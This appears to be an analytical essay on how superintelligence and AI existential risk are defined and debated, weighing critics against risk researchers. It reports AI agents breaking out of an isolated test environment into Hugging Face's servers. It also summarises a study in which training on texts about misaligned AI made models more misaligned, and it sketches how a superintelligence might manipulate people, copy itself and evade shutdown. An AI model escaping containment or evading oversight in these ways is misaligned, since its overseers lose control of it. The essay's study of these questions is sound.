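Superintelligence is hard to measure against human ability, because an exam on which the best people get full marks can't show how far a machine surpasses them. Testers need tasks that people fail but whose results people can check. For example, a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. Checking whether a machine's plan for governing a country is better than every human plan is much harder, because someone would have to carry out the plans to compare them. People could therefore confirm superhuman ability in mathematics long before they could confirm it in politics, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it in practically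 every field.

Predictions about superintelligence also depend on how far it is possible to surpass the best people. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because a careful adult never loses. In chess, programs now easily beat world champions. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in persuasion or military planning, and neither a definition of superintelligence nor a history of that definition can settle the question.

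Existential risk concerns possible futures, so asking whether something fits the definition is almost the same as asking how probable it is. Whether AI is an existential risk depends on whether the evidence gives a catastrophe more than a negligible chance. A historian can explain how newspapers came to print "5 per cent" next to "extinction", but that explanation doesn't establish whether the estimate is too high.

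### Who profits from the talk

Critics often point out that the people who talk about superintelligence gain from it. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power" in his *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that the heads of AI companies present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and control by a few people. Meanwhile, he writes, governments neglect warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs, and moderators who watch violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

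It would follow from this that superintelligence will never exist only if claims that serve their speakers were false. That premise can't be right, because there are interested parties on both sides. O'Sullivan sees a company's interest behind Altman's warnings about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a sceptic in a similar position, Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which also had something to lose from strict rules. If serving an interest made a claim false, it would be false both that AI seriously threatens humanity and that it doesn't.

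It is more reasonable to say that a speaker's interest makes a statement weaker evidence, sometimes worthless, but that interest alone does not usually make it evidence for the opposite. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then a chief executive announces that it will. If he would have said so whether or not it was true, your estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If he is one and a half times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, your estimate should rise to about 27 per cent. It should fall only if he is more likely to say it when it is false, perhaps because a company whose research has stalled needs investors most.

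O'Sullivan mostly doesn't rely on the stronger premise. His proposals concern who should decide what to build, and he writes that "none of this is about whether AGI" arrives. He doubts the predictions for a separate reason. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and the date has kept moving. This is evidence about the forecasters' record, not their motives. But he also writes of "non-existent AGI", which goes beyond the neutrality he claims, and he doesn't specify AGI in a way that would let anyone check whether it exists.

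That neutrality is hard to maintain. O'Sullivan objects that work on aligning future machines takes time away from addressing the harms that algorithms do now. This judgement about priorities depends partly on how probable the future harm is. His complaint would be easy to accept if the chance of extinction were one in a million, but it would need a much longer defence if the chance were one in ten. He seems to concede some danger, since he suggests international agreements to limit the most dangerous areas of AI research.

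The AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, wrote in 2025 of a "mythology around AGI" and argued that the promise of AGI has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps money flowing into the computing infrastructure on which the largest companies depend. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", since people can use it to justify almost any expense or harm. It cited Eric Schmidt, who said that human beings were not set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, building more data centres is worth the harm to the climate, because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. The institute regarded existential risk as a twin myth that also makes AI look all-powerful.

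The word "myth" suggests a falsehood, but the institute bases its doubts about AGI on evidence unrelated to who profits. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites scholars such as Emily Bender and Henry Farrell, who hold that large models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. Finally, it objects that the tests companies use as signs of progress towards AGI consist of closed questions, and that answering these is a poor stand-in for a task like curing cancer.

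This evidence varies in strength. The researchers doubted one route to AGI, which leaves other routes open, and they answered before systems such as Astra existed. The claim that models only remix is hard to test until someone specifies what would count as creating. The complaint about closed questions is the strongest, because it applies no matter how high the scores rise.

Foucault also did not assume that a discourse was wrong because it served someone's interests. He thought that few discourses gave as much room to ideology as clinical medicine and political economy, but that "this is not a sufficiently good reason" to regard all their statements as undermined by error. Nineteenth-century doctors gained authority by claiming to understand the insane, and some of the insane really were dying of a brain disease. He added that contradictions and gaps in a theory may indicate where ideology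 is at work. A critic might look for them in the argument that an AI company must hurry because its rivals are less careful. The argument suits any company that makes it, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that it is also correct in some situations.

### A breach and two readings of it

Even if powerful machines pose a real danger, the analysis can still explain how people speak of it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment meant to isolate them and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened whatever anyone calls it, and the same computers would have received the same commands if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

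People still have to decide what the breach is evidence of. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, called it "clear evidence" that nobody currently knows how to build such systems safely. He expected more powerful agents soon. Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that the agents had not cheated or hacked, but that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly and they had followed a logical path to an outside server. He blamed the panic on people's willingness to believe "industry-led narratives".

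The two men agree more than their tone suggests, since agents that take any path left open to them are presumably part of what worries Hobbhahn. They differ on whether to classify the breach as a configuration error, which engineers can correct, or as an early sign that people can't control such machines.

An archaeologist can explain how both classifications became available. Computer security specialists have long had a category for intrusions and procedures for tracing, repairing and reporting them. The other classification depends on connecting present systems with future ones, and whether that connection is sound is a question about machines. More capable agents might find more ways out, or precautions might improve just as fast. Several years of records might show which happens.

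The breach therefore doesn't refute a description of the rules by which people talk about AI. It counts more against some critics' claims about the machines themselves, such as the AI Now Institute's reference to "the shallowness of today's AI models". Even there it isn't decisive, because a computer virus can do enormous damage without any intelligence.

An incident could also give a historian reason to revise the description. If security specialists with no prior interest in AGI all described the breach, without prompting, as a step towards losing control of AI, that would suggest this reading depends less on a particular discourse than it seems to. The historian could check by comparing the first technical reports with the later commentary.

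### Building towards a definition

The bacterium that causes syphilis existed long before doctors had a word for it, but AGI will exist only if someone builds it. A definition can help bring that about. A company announces that it is building AGI and defines the term. Investors pay for chips and researchers, managers set targets that fit the definition, and engineers train systems to reach them. If they succeed, a system that meets the definition will exist partly because someone wrote that definition down.

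O'Sullivan is suspicious of this process. In his account, researchers who might have worked on AI that can explain its decisions join laboratories that make language models larger, and other approaches lack funding. He writes that "the future narrows to match the prediction", and he thinks this happens because the prediction attracted resources, not because it was accurate.

The history of computer chips supports part of this. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In the 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing road maps based on such doubling, so that the makers of machines, chemicals and chips would be ready for the next step at the same time. Moore's prediction thus helped produce the progress it described. But progress slowed when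 components became so small that shrinking them further was very difficult and expensive.

Money and a clear definition do not always produce the thing defined. Inventors have known for centuries exactly what a perpetual motion machine would have to do, and nobody has built one. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, hoping for general advances in AI. The initiative failed even on its own terms. So the feedback from definition to machine works only where the machine is physically possible and current technology can build it.

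This weakens O'Sullivan's contrast between accuracy and resources. Many forecasters of AGI have said that enough computing power and data would produce it. If companies pay for both and AGI results, those forecasters were right about the technology, whatever their motives. O'Sullivan could still say that nobody knows what other kinds of AI the same money would have produced.

With existential risk, the feedback can work in either direction. A warning may lead people to take precautions that help prevent the disaster it predicts. It may also make rivals hurry, and the AI Now Institute argues that talk of dangerous AI has encouraged the idea of an arms race with China. Anyone who estimates the risk should therefore say whether the figure allows for people's responses to it.

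### Can machines respond to what people call them?

Hacking's looping effect depends on people learning how others classify them. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, argues that digital assistants can't do this. She calls them members of an indifferent kind that designers have made to look like an interactive one. On her account, the designers respond to the classification instead. On the day Apple launched Siri in October 2011, people on social media compared it to Skynet, the computer system that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. Fellows draws on research by Andrea Guzman, who argues that Apple had expected such comparisons and made Siri a deferential female assistant to counter them. The fictional category therefore changed the machine only through people who knew the stories.

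Language models are more directly connected to what people write about them, because they learn from huge collections of text, some of it about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects how models behave by training models from scratch on texts with different amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Adding artificially written documents about misaligned AI made the models behave in notably more misaligned ways, and adding documents about aligned AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later stages of training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

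Tsou's dogs change because breeders choose which ones to mate, whereas descriptions themselves change these models' behaviour, even if nobody intends it. A model doesn't need to know that a description applies to it. It may learn how texts about AI usually continue, and then continue in the same way when someone puts it in the role of an AI. A patient diagnosed with multiple personality, by contrast, could resent the label or campaign against it. Language models thus fall between Hacking's two kinds, since descriptions can change them, as they can change people, but the models need not be aware of being described.

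The loop would be complete if researchers published reports of a model's bad behaviour and the next model learned from them. The experiment makes this plausible, but it used small models and specially written documents, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in the largest systems. If the effect is strong, some writing about dangerous AI may make AI slightly more dangerous. Discourse would then literally help to make its object, although through training and not through what Foucault called rules of formation.

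### Evidence about the machines

Measurements of a system's abilities are most useful for deciding whether it meets a definition, as long as the definition names tasks that people can give it. Measurements repeated over several years also support predictions, though a trend can stop. Measurements of ability are much less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on what a system tends to do when it has the opportunity and how closely people watch it.

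Incident reports can show that a certain kind of failure is possible, and a long period without incidents can't rule it out. The reports are a poor guide to how often it happens, because companies have a lot of influence over what outsiders learn. CBS News reports that the independent researchers who investigated the agents' conduct had six days of access to limited records at OpenAI.

People also need to know whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which they can't learn from a test or an incident. The review by Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, is useful here because it sets out three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI in numbered premises. By existential risk they mainly mean human extinction. They drew on journalism, blogs and interviews, and did not claim that any one critic accepts a whole argument.

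The *distraction argument* that Swoboda and colleagues examine is close to O'Sullivan's. Talk of existential risk is supposed to distract people from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They conclude that the argument lacks empirical support, though they allow that there may be some trade-offs.

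Swoboda et al. and O'Sullivan both cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for opposite purposes. Swoboda et al. count it as attention to present harms because it deals with bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan admits that it mentions such harms, but objects that its most forceful obligations fall on the makers of very large models. These descriptions are compatible, but the two sides disagree over whether attention means mentioning a harm or imposing duties because of it. A study that counted the two separately could make progress where a few examples from either side can't.

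The *argument from human frailty* is that AI could destroy humanity only with the help of human failings such as carelessness or malice. Its conclusion is that, because we already have good reason to fight those failings, we need not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many researchers might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call this lack of coordination another frailty, but if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the advice to reduce frailty gives no guidance. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter.

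According to the *checkpoints argument*, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. They could decline to build it, keep control of its energy and chips, deny it weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think most of these chances would be gone once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into weapons systems and copy itself. Before then, people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, but no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

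The claim about what a superintelligence could do is the weakest part of the review. It relies on Bostrom's definition, which includes social skills such as persuasion. But being better than any human at persuasion doesn't mean being able to persuade everyone, just as a perfect player can't beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. The review's point about recognising the danger in time is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on how far ability can exceed the human level.

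Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the review, works for the Future of Life Institute. This is a reason to read the review carefully, as with a company executive's warning, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong, and readers can check the numbered premises for themselves. Even if the review is right throughout, it shows only that three objections fail, which leaves the size of the risk open.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from an argument for existential risk. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways. Technical obstacles or a ban on the research might keep AI from becoming so powerful. Powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might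 reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do.

Suppose someone gives each of these safeguards an even chance of holding if the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then one half to the fourth power, or about 6 per cent. If each safeguard has only a one in ten chance of holding, the chance of destruction is about 66 per cent. Trends in AI ability are evidence about the first safeguard, and tests of how well people can supervise AI are evidence about the last. The chance of a ban depends partly on what governments can come to regard as a danger, which a history of how people talk about AI can help explain.
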